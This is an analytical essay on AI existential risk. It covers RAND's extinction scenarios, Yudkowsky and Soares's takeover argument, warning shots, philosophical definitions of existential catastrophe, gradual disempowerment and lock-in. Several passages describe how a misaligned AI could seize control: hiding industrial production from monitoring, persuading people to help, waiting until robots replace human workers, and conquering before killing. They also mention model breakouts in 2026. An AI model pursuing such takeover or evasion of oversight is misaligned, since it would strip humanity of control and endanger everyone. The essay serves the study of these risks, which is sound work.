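Nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Even if an AI could launch every nuclear warhead in the world (more than 12,000), the explosions couldn't reach everyone and the fallout couldn't contaminate all usable farmland. The fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Vermeer calls such a war cataclysmic but expects some people would survive and might rebuild the population.

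The team did consider a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. Vermeer thinks that even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, a more hopeful estimate than Rodriguez's. But the team judged that an attacker could probably get close to 100% lethality and spread the disease quickly around the world. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, so an AI would have to find another way to infect or kill them.

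If AI only sped up ordinary global warming, people could move toward the poles. But industry can also make greenhouse gases that are far more potent than carbon dioxide and persist for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a smaller amount of these gases than the world's yearly output of plastic could heat the Earth until people had nowhere left to live. An AI would have to organize the production and hide it from international monitoring.

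So a team of sceptics who expected to find no route to extinction found two that they couldn't rule out. Both would be immensely difficult, and Vermeer says that an AI would fail unless it had all four of the following:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
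4. the ability to keep operating without people, because it would have to finish the job after society had collapsed.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarizes the report as finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. But Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities in the future, perhaps unintentionally, and notes that developers are already trying to make their systems more autonomous. It may also become easier for an AI to gain control of physical systems. A separate RAND paper on robotics warns that a single software update could let a hostile AI control millions of robots.

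The requirement that an AI aim at extinction is the most questionable of the four. Vermeer adds that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, which is plausible for hazards that an AI would have to use as weapons. But in Critch and Tsimerman's machine economy, people starve although nobody wants them dead, and none of the three hazards that RAND examined is like this.

Vermeer argues that people care a great deal about the benefits of AI and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe, so he doesn't conclude that developers should stop. He prefers reducing the number of nuclear weapons, limiting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics. Those measures would also help against human attackers, though they wouldn't do much about an AI that had already taken over.

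### Would a superintelligence leave anyone alive?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known argument that AI would cause human extinction in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Hiscott's *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's central claim is that if developers build superhuman AI, people will lose control of it by default. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the AI would then most likely consume the Earth for resources in pursuit of some goal of its own, killing humanity in the process. Extinction needn't be the goal, because almost any large project can use more energy and material.

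They don't claim to be certain. They compare the title to what someone might shout at a friend about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor could conceivably save the friend. Soares also said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that his prediction is conditional on developers building superhuman AI with anything like today's methods and understanding.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about how AI could kill nearly everyone relies on the gap in ability between people and a superintelligence. The relevant chapter, "We'd Lose", has an online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, which discusses technologies that such an AI might realistically develop and why people would struggle to contain it. A review in Lawfare objects that the thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first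 superhuman system. It says Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled any of these open questions and perhaps can't.

Sceptics about extinction usually begin with human resilience. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* presents their case that humans have survived every disaster so far and that even a global nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone. But *Extinction of the human species* points to cataclysms in the distant past that might wipe people out if they happened today. A better argument is that people are so widely dispersed. Several teams in the 2022 tournament doubted that an AI would bother to search every remote island and village.

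If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the AI's motive, it wouldn't need to search for villagers. They would die when it took the forests and farmland they live on, or when waste heat and pollution from its industry made their region unlivable. RAND's work on greenhouse gases gives this reply some support, because it suggests that industry on an achievable scale could make the whole planet uninhabitable. But the AI would need to build enormous numbers of mines, factories and power stations, and people would have time to notice them and fight back unless it already controlled the places where it was building.

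*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), by the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, argues that RAND tested the wrong thing, because an AI could take control without first killing everyone. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. An AI that had taken control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and at any speed it chose. The Observatory also sees no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to three hazards that human analysts have thought of.

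The example of Rotterdam is better evidence about conquest than about extinction. The Dutch gave up because surrender looked safer than more bombing, and people who expected to die either way would have had less reason to stop fighting. One reader objected that the Observatory had changed the subject, since RAND had deliberately considered only methods of killing everyone. Another asked for at least one concrete method. The Observatory answered that an AI in permanent control would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

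Suppose a hidden community has a 95% chance of escaping discovery in any decade. Its chance of staying hidden is about 60% over a century, but only 8% over five centuries. Remoteness therefore protects people much less against an adversary that keeps looking for them than against a disaster that ends.

An AI would also need people at first. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone before it could run its own supply chain would risk destroying itself. People run the supply chain for computer chips, which is one of the most complicated in the world. But an AI could wait. In Critch and Tsimerman's takeover story, the AI rulers keep people entertained until their robots can do everything. The need for human workers would therefore delay extinction but not prevent it, and the delay would help only if people realized they were in danger.

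### Whether people would get a warning

*Preparing for a warning shot* defines a warning shot as a public display of misalignment that falls short of an existential disaster. The essay considers warning shots more plausible now that AI abilities have turned out to be so uneven, with a system brilliant at one task and poor at the next. In early arguments about AI safety, people often assumed that there would be no warning shots and that everything would look fine until humanity had lost.

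titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, goes further and suggests that faulty AI systems could practically guarantee a warning. Leeroy Jenkins was a video-game character whose player became famous for charging into battle before his team was ready. If many AI systems were inclined to rebel, some would misjudge their strength and try too early. With 300 such systems, each with an independent 1% chance of making that mistake, the chance of at least one premature attempt would be 95%. Copies of a single model would tend to make the same judgement, however, so 300 copies might all wait.

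In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker systems could cause visible disasters, but argue that a superintelligence would give no warning, because an AI capable of killing everyone wouldn't make clumsy mistakes that left people time to shut it down. The breakouts at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 are compatible with both positions. They were public and did limited harm, and the models involved could not have taken over the world. Developers could learn from incidents like these, or they could fix the faults in one model and wrongly conclude that they had solved the problem.

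People would also have to respond well to a warning. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* examines several possible warnings, including AI-caused pandemics and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and calls it quite plausible that none will produce an adequate response. A warning is useful only if it comes early enough for people to act on it. They also have to know what to do, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* They compare AI companies with OceanGate, whose submersible *Titan* imploded on a dive to the *Titanic* in 2023, years after engineers had raised concerns about its design.

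A disaster that serves as a warning could even do enough damage to make the next one harder to stop. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history. After a terrorist attack at one airport, planes were diverted to another. It became so crowded that planes had to taxi on the runway used for takeoff, and two of them collided there.

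## What it means to lose humanity's long-term potential

Whether an AI catastrophe is existential depends on what happens to humanity's long-term potential, and philosophers disagree about what that potential is.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's revised definition of existential risk, from 2013, covers any risk that threatens an early end to intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) more briefly defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction.

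Ord doesn't mention extinction separately because it is only one way to lose all of humanity's potential. He also drops "permanent", although he still means it, as a later paper, *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, shows when he writes of "irrevocably destroying" the potential. Without "drastic", the definition could seem to require that no potential is left. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* suggests that losing "the vast majority" of it should be enough. Ord drops "desirable" as well, so readers have to understand that "potential" means the potential for good futures, since losing the possibility of a horrible future would be no loss.

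Replacing "intelligent life" with "humanity" changes the meaning less than it seems to. Ord singles out humans because they are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons, and he says "humanity" should include any new moral agents that humans give rise to. The terms still differ if humans die out and another intelligent species evolves on Earth, because that species would be intelligent life from Earth but wouldn't descend from humanity. For this reason, Convergence Analysis prefers to speak of humanity and its "descendants", and quotes Bostrom as saying that the fate of such a species would not strictly be part of humanity's future.

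### From extinction to expected value

Among several definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) starts with the simplest, the extinction of the human species, and refines it to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. (Sentient life can have experiences such as pleasure and pain.) Greaves specifies premature extinction because humans will die out eventually even if everything goes well, since the universe will one day be unable to support life. The definition isn't limited to humans because they might evolve into a different species, which needn't be bad. It also doesn't matter whether they stay on Earth.

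A definition that covers only early extinction is too narrow. A nuclear war could reduce humanity to a small population of subsistence farmers who never rebuild an advanced civilization. A totalitarian government could use technology to control the whole world forever, and extreme climate change could permanently shrink the number of people the Earth can feed. Humanity doesn't go extinct early in these cases, but they could be about as bad as extinction. Greaves proposes to count any event that is nearly as bad as extinction or worse.

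The yardstick only works for people who think extinction would be enormously bad, and not everyone does. On some ethical views, nobody is harmed if happy people never come into existence. Other views give preventing suffering a very high priority, or put great weight on the harm humans do to animals. Greaves points out that people who hold such views may still want a word for disasters like permanent tyranny, but they would need a different yardstick.

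One could define an existential catastrophe as an event that in fact causes the loss of a large part of the future's value. Under this definition, nobody can be sure at the time that a catastrophe has happened, since a dictatorship that looks permanent might collapse. Seemingly harmless events could also count. If you help someone across the road, you slightly change the timing of other people's lives and so, eventually, which children are born. If the result a century later is a permanent dictatorship, helping that person was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but not absurd, because refusing to help could just as easily have led to a tyrant, so the definition gives no one a reason to stop helping.

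If we counted an event only for the harm that is part of it, as drownings are part of a tsunami, we would exclude helping, because it only caused the catastrophe. But we would also exclude extinction, because on this way of thinking most of what makes it so bad is the loss of everything that would have come later.

Greaves therefore prefers expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Let *E[V]* be the expected value of the future as things stand, *E_C[V]* its expected value if event *C* happens, and *E_X[V]* its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. Then *C* is an existential catastrophe if

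$$E[V]-E_C[V] > \alpha\,\bigl(E[V]-E_X[V]\bigr)$$

where *α* is some large fraction. The right-hand side uses painless extinction to measure how much there is to lose. A future full of suffering could be worse than extinction, in which case the loss would be more than 100%.

### The best future or the expected one

In a note, Ord considers whether humanity's potential is the value of the best future still open to it. Greaves objects that hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible, since even after extinction a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble every human atom by atom.

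Her more serious counterexample is a worldwide dictatorship that people have only about a 1% chance of ever overthrowing. The best possible future is as good as it was before the takeover, so on this reading humanity has lost none of its potential. Expected value gives a more sensible answer. Suppose, for illustration, that extinction is worth 0, a free future 100 and a future under the dictatorship 5. If people had been certain of staying free, the takeover would lower the expected value from 100 to just under 6, a loss of 94%. If they then overthrew the regime, Greaves would say that a catastrophe had been followed by its opposite, which Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt call an existential eucatastrophe.

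In his note, Ord also considers how well the future would go if humanity acted as well as it could. Greaves rejects this reading too, because it assumes away the danger that people will act badly. A permanent dictatorship is such a bad prospect because nobody expects the people in charge to act as well as they could. She concludes that "potential", properly understood, means expected value.

The choice of baseline matters a good deal if humanity is likely to waste its opportunities. In Forethought's *Better futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill puts the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century above 80%, but he expects a future without one to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible futures. By his estimates, humanity is on course to fall more than 90% short of the best future even if no catastrophe happens. That shortfall doesn't count as a loss when the baseline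 is the expected future, because he already expects it.

When loss is measured in expected value, the more certain people are that a disaster is coming, the less it counts as a catastrophe when it arrives. Suppose the future is worth 100 without a permanent AI takeover and 5 with one. Someone who thinks the chance of a takeover is 10% expects a future worth 90.5, so a takeover would destroy 94% of that value. Someone who thinks the chance is 95% expects a future worth only 9.75, so a takeover would destroy 49%. Greaves makes the same point in general terms, noting that an outcome people already think nearly certain is close to being the status quo. The problem largely disappears if people judge the takeover from an earlier time, when it was still avoidable, but then they have to agree on the time.

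### How much has to be lost

Greaves suggests 90% as a value for *α* but says 50% would also be reasonable. She accepts this vagueness because the idea of an existential catastrophe is itself vague. But a dictatorship that destroyed 70% of humanity's expected future would count as an existential catastrophe at 50% and not at 90%, so two people could agree on everything else about it and still disagree about whether it was one.

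The cutoff matters in practice for anyone who follows Bostrom's rule of thumb, which is to maximize the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. With a cutoff of 90%, a future that had lost 85% of its value would count as OK. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against the rule on the grounds that many other ways of improving the long-term future may do as much good as preventing existential catastrophes.

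The size of the loss isn't enough on its own either. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all their lives. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything is back to normal. If there were enough victims, the loss of expected value would be as large as in extinction, yet humanity would then have as good a future as before. Greaves admits that the case is unrealistic, but uses it to explain why one might require the loss to be permanent, as Bostrom had explicitly done.

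### Finding out that the future is bad

In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship takes over the world, and a resistance movement forms in the hope of overthrowing it. Only the dictators' inner circle knows that their AI technology has already made the regime permanent. Years later, everyone finds out. Most people would say that the takeover was the catastrophe and that the discovery only revealed it.

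The mathematics needs some care to give this answer, because the discovery does sharply lower people's expectations. Suppose they had put the chance that the regime was permanent at 10%. On the scale used above, they expected a future worth 90.5. Conditioning, the standard way to update probabilities, means working out how likely each future is given that the discovery happens. People would be very unlikely to make such a discovery unless the regime really was permanent, so the expected value falls to about 5, and under this method the discovery itself counts as an existential catastrophe.

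Greaves instead uses counterfactual imaging, which she takes from decision theory. This means considering what would happen if the discovery were made to occur while everything it doesn't cause stayed the same. Finding evidence that a regime is permanent doesn't make it permanent, so the probability of permanence stays at 10%, and in the other 90% of cases the evidence is misleading. The expected value is still 90.5, so the discovery destroys nothing. The takeover does cause a huge loss, judged from before it happened.

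Catastrophes that everyone already knows about pose a further puzzle. If a permanent dictatorship had begun in 2010, people in 2023 would already have known about it, so taking it into account again would not lower their expectations. Greaves answers that one should judge the event by the evidence people had before it happened.

An alternative is to use objective chances, which don't depend on what anyone knows. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", and he could have been right or wrong. The chance that a regime will fall can be close to zero while the resistance is still hopeful. But physics, biology and political science may each give a different chance for the same event, and it isn't obvious which to use. Greaves narrowly prefers to rely on evidence. Her final definition covers any event that causes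 "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity", though she thinks it would also be reasonable to base the definition on what actually happens.

### A million people for a million years

A forecaster can't look up the expected value of humanity. Ord and Cotton-Barratt suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition, with no value judgements, might have advantages. She is doubtful, and notes that making a definition more descriptive usually also makes it narrower.

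In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe and 11 who were worried about it, to find out why they disagreed so much. Their final median forecasts for 2100 were 0.12% and 20%, respectively. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which either the world population stays below one million or annual world output stays below $1 trillion (in 2022 dollars) for a million years. The population or output must fall below its threshold before 2100 and remain there without interruption.

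These conditions are precise, but nobody will ever be able to check them, because they require a collapse to last a million years and *Homo sapiens* is only about 300,000 years old. If the population stayed below one million for 900,000 years and then recovered, the collapse would not count as unrecoverable. The economic condition can also give odd results. A trillion dollars is about 1% of the world's output in 2022, so falling below it would be a disaster for eight billion people. But ten million people could each earn $50,000 a year and still be below it, and if they lived like that for a million years, they would count as a collapsed civilization.

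The Forecasting Research Institute had wanted to use something closer to Ord's definition. In March 2024, lead author Josh Rosenberg explained why it didn't, in the comments on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*. After several interviews with experts, the team still had no satisfactory way to decide whether an "unrecoverable dystopia" had occurred, and the loss of long-term potential was even harder to judge. The advisers who were worried about AI risk thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of what mattered.

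Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed. He estimated that only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI takeover would meet the institute's definition. He saw no reason for the economy to collapse, since AI systems in power would probably make it grow enormously, and he expected them to keep some people alive.

He described several takeovers that the definition would miss. In one, AI systems kill hundreds of millions or billions of people but leave the rest a tiny share of the universe's resources, perhaps a trillionth, which would still be plenty to live on. In others, without killing people on a large scale, they gain influence over a powerful country, or win legal rights and then peacefully outcompete people until they own nearly everything. They might also keep people for their own purposes and force them to act against their will. In the last example,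 AI systems kill nearly everyone, freeze fewer than a million people and later restore the population, so it falls below one million but not for long enough to meet the definition.

If Greenblatt is right, someone who thought there was a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe through AI takeover would have to report 5% under this definition. Rosenberg replied that the definition seemed to capture much of the risk for the worried participants in the study. The team had also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the two groups still disagreed widely. That is good evidence that they disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive, but it is less useful against Greenblatt's objection, because a peaceful takeover would not meet the 60% test either. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, one of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts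 did so partly by moving probability from existential catastrophe to "takeover", so the distinction mattered to at least one participant.

The study also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. That description could also fit a future in which people choose to rely on AI advisers that really serve their interests, or gradually become artificial beings themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its wording may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good. Greenblatt suggested asking whether the AI systems in control would have the power to kill or torture humans easily. He added that the systems must also either not be successors people had chosen, or differ so badly from what people intended that those who chose them would regret it.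 Rosenberg found the suggestion helpful, but whether someone would have regretted a choice is much harder to judge than how many people survived.

### Worthy successors

Suppose the last humans die peacefully in 2300, having chosen to have no more children, and leave the world to artificial beings who are wise, kind and happy. Humanity is then extinct under the 2022 tournament's biological definition of "human". But Bostrom and Ord need not count this as an existential catastrophe, because the successors are intelligent life from Earth and moral agents whom humans created. Greenblatt likewise counts chosen successors as human.

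The definitions give different results if the successors are intelligent but feel nothing. Bostrom's first condition is still not met, because intelligent life from Earth survives, so his answer depends on whether its future is "desirable". Ord's answer depends on whether a being without feelings can be a moral agent. Greaves's extinction-based definition requires successors to be sentient, so these would not prevent a catastrophe. But in a note on her broader approach, she allows that the future could still be good if they created large numbers of other beings with very good lives.

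Nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine is conscious, so people would have to decide whether to let machines replace humanity without knowing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the machines are conscious, and that their future would be as valuable as humanity's if they are and worth nothing if they aren't. Letting them replace humanity would then lose half the expected value of the future, which is well below a 90% cutoff and exactly at a 50% one.

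Consent makes little difference to this calculation. If the same happy machines had killed eight billion people to take their place, the deaths would be horrific, but they might be a small loss compared with the value of a very long future. Someone who thinks morality is mainly about what happens to people who already exist would reject this calculation.

### Good lives under permanent rulers

The comfortable world without human choice is harder to classify, whether its permanent rulers are AI systems or people. It doesn't fit Ord's description of an unrecoverable dystopia, a world locked into a terrible form "with little or no value". But his definition of existential catastrophe might still apply if the rulers have closed off much better futures.

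Whether the rulers have destroyed humanity's long-term potential depends partly on how many people there could have been. Say they keep ten billion people on Earth and forbid anyone to settle space, while a free humanity would have had an even chance of filling a thousand similar planets. If the value of the future is the total wellbeing in it, the ban destroys 99.8% of the expected value. As *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* explains, a small population with excellent lives achieves almost none of the possible value on this view, but could achieve almost all of it on others. Some philosophers think that extra people add less value the more there are, or that a life adds value only if it is above a certain level of wellbeing. For them, the rulers' small and happy world might be close to ideal.

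If the rulers allowed people to settle space and live well there, the main loss would be self-government. Greaves mostly discusses losses of welfare, but she allows that a large enough loss of another kind of value could also be an existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks freedom is only a means to a good life would see little wrong with such a world, as long as the rulers could be relied on to keep ruling well.

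Relying on that is risky when nobody can remove the rulers. If potential were the best future still possible, the lock-in might not reduce it, because perfectly wise rulers could still choose that future. Expected value also depends on how likely they are to choose it, to become cruel, or to make a mistake that nobody else can correct. Under the institute's 2023 definition, a world with ten billion people and a rich economy has not suffered a catastrophe, regardless of these risks or how long the rulers stay in power.

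## Permanent losses that people survive

Most of humanity could live through an AI catastrophe and still lose the best of its possible futures. Researchers describe four outcomes of this kind. Civilization could collapse and never recover, people could lose their influence over a civilization that carries on without them, one regime or set of values could become impossible to change, or the future could contain suffering on a vast scale. Explaining how each loss would begin is usually easier than explaining why it would be permanent.

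### Collapse without recovery

In an unrecoverable collapse, civilization breaks down and the survivors never rebuild it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that recovery doesn't have to bring back today's institutions or technologies. A society of canal boats and windmills could count as a recovery if it still had a good future ahead of it.

Most stories about AI catastrophes start with one overwhelming system. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis, because a single abrupt event settles humanity's fate. Under Kasirzadeh's alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until an event it could once have survived makes it collapse permanently. She compares this to the damage greenhouse gases do as many seemingly minor emissions add up.

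Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs. Faked videos have made people distrust whatever they see, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then a cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Distrust hinders repairs, regional conflicts grow into wars, and governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another.

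Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has always recovered when civilizations collapsed. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed, so a collapse in one region could quickly become global. That is a better reason to expect a collapse to spread than to expect it to last. Still, its global reach could make recovery harder. After the western Roman Empire fell, scholars in Constantinople and Baghdad preserved books that western Europeans later recovered, and a worldwide collapse would leave no such neighbors. But survivors today would inherit far more books, tools and scrap metal than anyone had in the year 500.

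Whether a collapse is permanent depends on a race between recovery and extinction. Suppose that in each century the survivors have a probability *r* of rebuilding and a probability *x* of dying out. If these probabilities stay constant, the chance that they never rebuild is

$$\frac{x}{x+r}$$

With *r* at 5% and *x* at 1%, this is about 17%, and it would take about 1,700 years on average to reach either outcome. For the chance to exceed 90%, *r* would have to be less than a ninth of *x*. Making a collapse permanent therefore takes more than a slow recovery. Something has to keep the chance of rebuilding very low, such as a ruined climate, a shortage of coal and oil that people can reach with simple tools, or automated weapons that attack anyone who rebuilds. Kasirzadeh doesn't identify such an obstacle in her story, and she presents irreversible collapse only as a possible ending.

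### Losing influence step by step

Permanent disempowerment can happen without any breakdown. Sienicki and Sienicki define it as the permanent loss of both meaningful influence over civilization's direction and any realistic means of regaining that influence. People who delegate decisions to AI systems are not disempowered in this sense as long as they could still take those decisions back.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, made the best-known argument that this could happen without a takeover, a sudden jump in AI abilities or any plan by AI systems to gain power. They observe that the economy, culture and the state serve people reasonably well. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But the systems also need people to run them, so they have to keep people alive, educated and fairly cooperative. They think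 this dependence may matter more than voting, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

The economy depends on people to do its work and, because they earn wages, to buy what it produces. Pay for work has made up about 60% of US output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because you earn money too. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages and, unless someone redistributes the profits, their spending power. Companies would then produce more for other companies and for AI systems. A company that insisted on human oversight would fall behind faster rivals. People would also stop training for jobs they expected to lose, which would give companies even more reason to replace them.

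Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by AI profits with today's rentier states, which get their money from oil or similar sources and so have less reason to listen to their citizens. A government with obedient machines would also not have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Harmful ideologies have always needed living believers, so a movement that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. That limit would disappear if AI systems could create, spread and respond to ideas among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues see an early hint of this in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to play in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and later models were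 trained on the text. A few lines of prompting could make even another company's model play the same character. Sydney did little harm, but it shows that an idea can persist partly because machines reproduce it easily.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. If human incomes started at 60% of the economy and grew by 2% a year while the whole economy grew by 10%, then after 50 years people would have 2.7 times their original income but only 1.4% of the total. They might feel better off than ever. But AI-run companies competing for the same land, water and energy could outbid them, and food could become unaffordable even while entertainment was almost free.

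Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of the three systems to keep another in check only shifts the problem. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone a basic income, for example, citizens would depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for its own. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that aligning each AI system with its developer's intentions would not solve the problem, because each AI system could do its job properly while society as a whole moved further from what people want.

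### Whether people would let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, society slides toward disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people who stood to lose from a new technology have organized against it. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people can decline to walk through. Expectations also change events. A bank can fail because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Jedlička thinks fear or hope about advanced AI could likewise set off a "social singularity", an abrupt social upheaval that begins before the technology arrives.

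The American campaigns against data centers in 2026 suggest that people won't all submit quietly. This objection weakens the case for a smooth decline more than the case for the outcome itself, because people can resist and lose. Kulveit and colleagues expect people who hold back from using AI to lose ground to those who don't, and they expect companies that profit from AI to spend some of that money on shaping laws and public opinion. Timing also matters, because a general strike would lose nearly all its power once machines ran the ports and power stations. But early unrest could speed up the process if a frightened government responded by automating its police.

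*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a corporate form for AI agents, argues more optimistically that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. People don't automatically lose political power when the economy no longer needs their labor. Politicians court pensioners, who mostly don't work, and Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth. But Norwegians still staff their own army, courts and ministries. Kulveit and colleagues have in mind a state where AI systems do those jobs too, draft the laws and advise the politicians. No country has tested how much influence voters would have in such a state.

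Some researchers look for early signs of disempowerment in individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how people use language models in real life. It treats people as empowered if they see reality accurately, know what matters to them and act accordingly. It considers how using an AI assistant might undermine this. It also suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI systems before they compete with AI systems working alone. But findings about individuals are weak evidence of permanent loss, because someone who relies too much on a chatbot can usually stop.

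A society that relies on AI to make decisions may find it increasingly hard to stop. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that institutions lose the ability to make difficult decisions when they stop practicing. Experts leave, and eventually nobody knows enough to challenge what the AI systems recommend. In Sahoo's simulation, this loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, and safeguards such as procedures for contesting AI decisions only delay that point to 25 to 35 years. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions and aren't forecasts.

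Lost skills alone are also a weak reason to expect people to lose control permanently, since they can relearn what their grandparents knew. The loss of control is more likely to be permanent if the AI systems would stop people from taking it back, or if so many people would starve during the changeover that nobody dared to try.

### Goals that never change

Permanence is part of the definition of lock-in. Under one definition collected in *What is lock-in?*, a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably remain true for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel uses a narrower definition, in which a single AGI makes the decisions at the highest level of the world order and its values never change. He calls the lock-in global if the AGI's power extends to all life that originated on Earth.

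Lock-in can be good or bad. A permanent ban on torture would be a lock-in, and most people would welcome it. A lock-in is an existential catastrophe only if it rules out most of the good futures that humanity could otherwise have had.

For years, little detailed work supported the idea of lock-in. Holden Karnofsky had argued that the present century might be the most important in history, partly because AI could make societies stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, he called lock-in one of the weakest points in his argument and his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman, gave a fuller argument. It concluded that AGI would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It did not argue that this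 was likely.

Their argument begins with preserving the goals. Human institutions drift because founders die and their successors reinterpret the rules. Computers can store a description of someone's values indefinitely, however detailed, by keeping several copies and correcting errors. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage in any year. A single copy would almost certainly not survive for 10,000 years. With seven copies in different places and a yearly check that restores the majority version, the record is lost only if at least four copies are damaged in the same year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing the record within a million years is about 1 in 29,000.

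Interpreting a constitution is harder than storing its text, because nobody writing one today could foresee every dispute in the year 50,000. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could keep AI systems that understand the original values, or even a detailed simulation of a founder's brain, and consult them about new cases. If a simulated founder began to change their mind, the institution could restart the simulation from the original copy. This would prevent accidental drift better than it would prevent manipulation, because the restarted founder would know nothing about the new world, and whoever explained it to them could influence their answer.

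The AI systems must also pursue the stored goals, which requires a solution to the alignment problem. If developers can't reliably give AI systems the goals they want, a would-be permanent ruler can't either. But a misaligned system that had taken power would have its own reasons to make sure its successors shared its goals, so a failure of alignment could replace the ruler's intended lock-in with one that nobody wanted.

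AI would change politics most through enforcement. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services, and that rulers have to fear revolts and coups. AI systems could monitor the population, run the administration and fight, without sympathizing with protesters or wanting power for themselves. A ruler with such systems would no longer need people to do this work, but the systems would still need chips, electricity and repairs. The ruler would have to automate those too or keep depending on the people who supply them.

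Rulers also die, but an AI system doesn't age and copies of it can replace damaged ones, so an AI regime need never face a struggle over succession. A human dictator could leave instructions for AI systems to follow after the dictator's death. Copies in many places would also protect the regime from earthquakes, fires and most other local disasters.

The remaining threat comes from rivals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume the institution has overwhelming power, for instance because most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. A locked-in regime in one country would be much less secure, since other countries could invade it, outgrow it or tempt its citizens to leave. Settlers on distant planets could also become rivals, unless the regime sent its own AI systems with them.

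The natural objection is that no regime has ever been permanent. The Japanese imperial house has survived for some 1,500 years, but actual power passed from emperors to regents, shoguns and elected politicians. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime would need an annual risk of falling no higher than about 1 in 1.4 million, far lower than any government has achieved.

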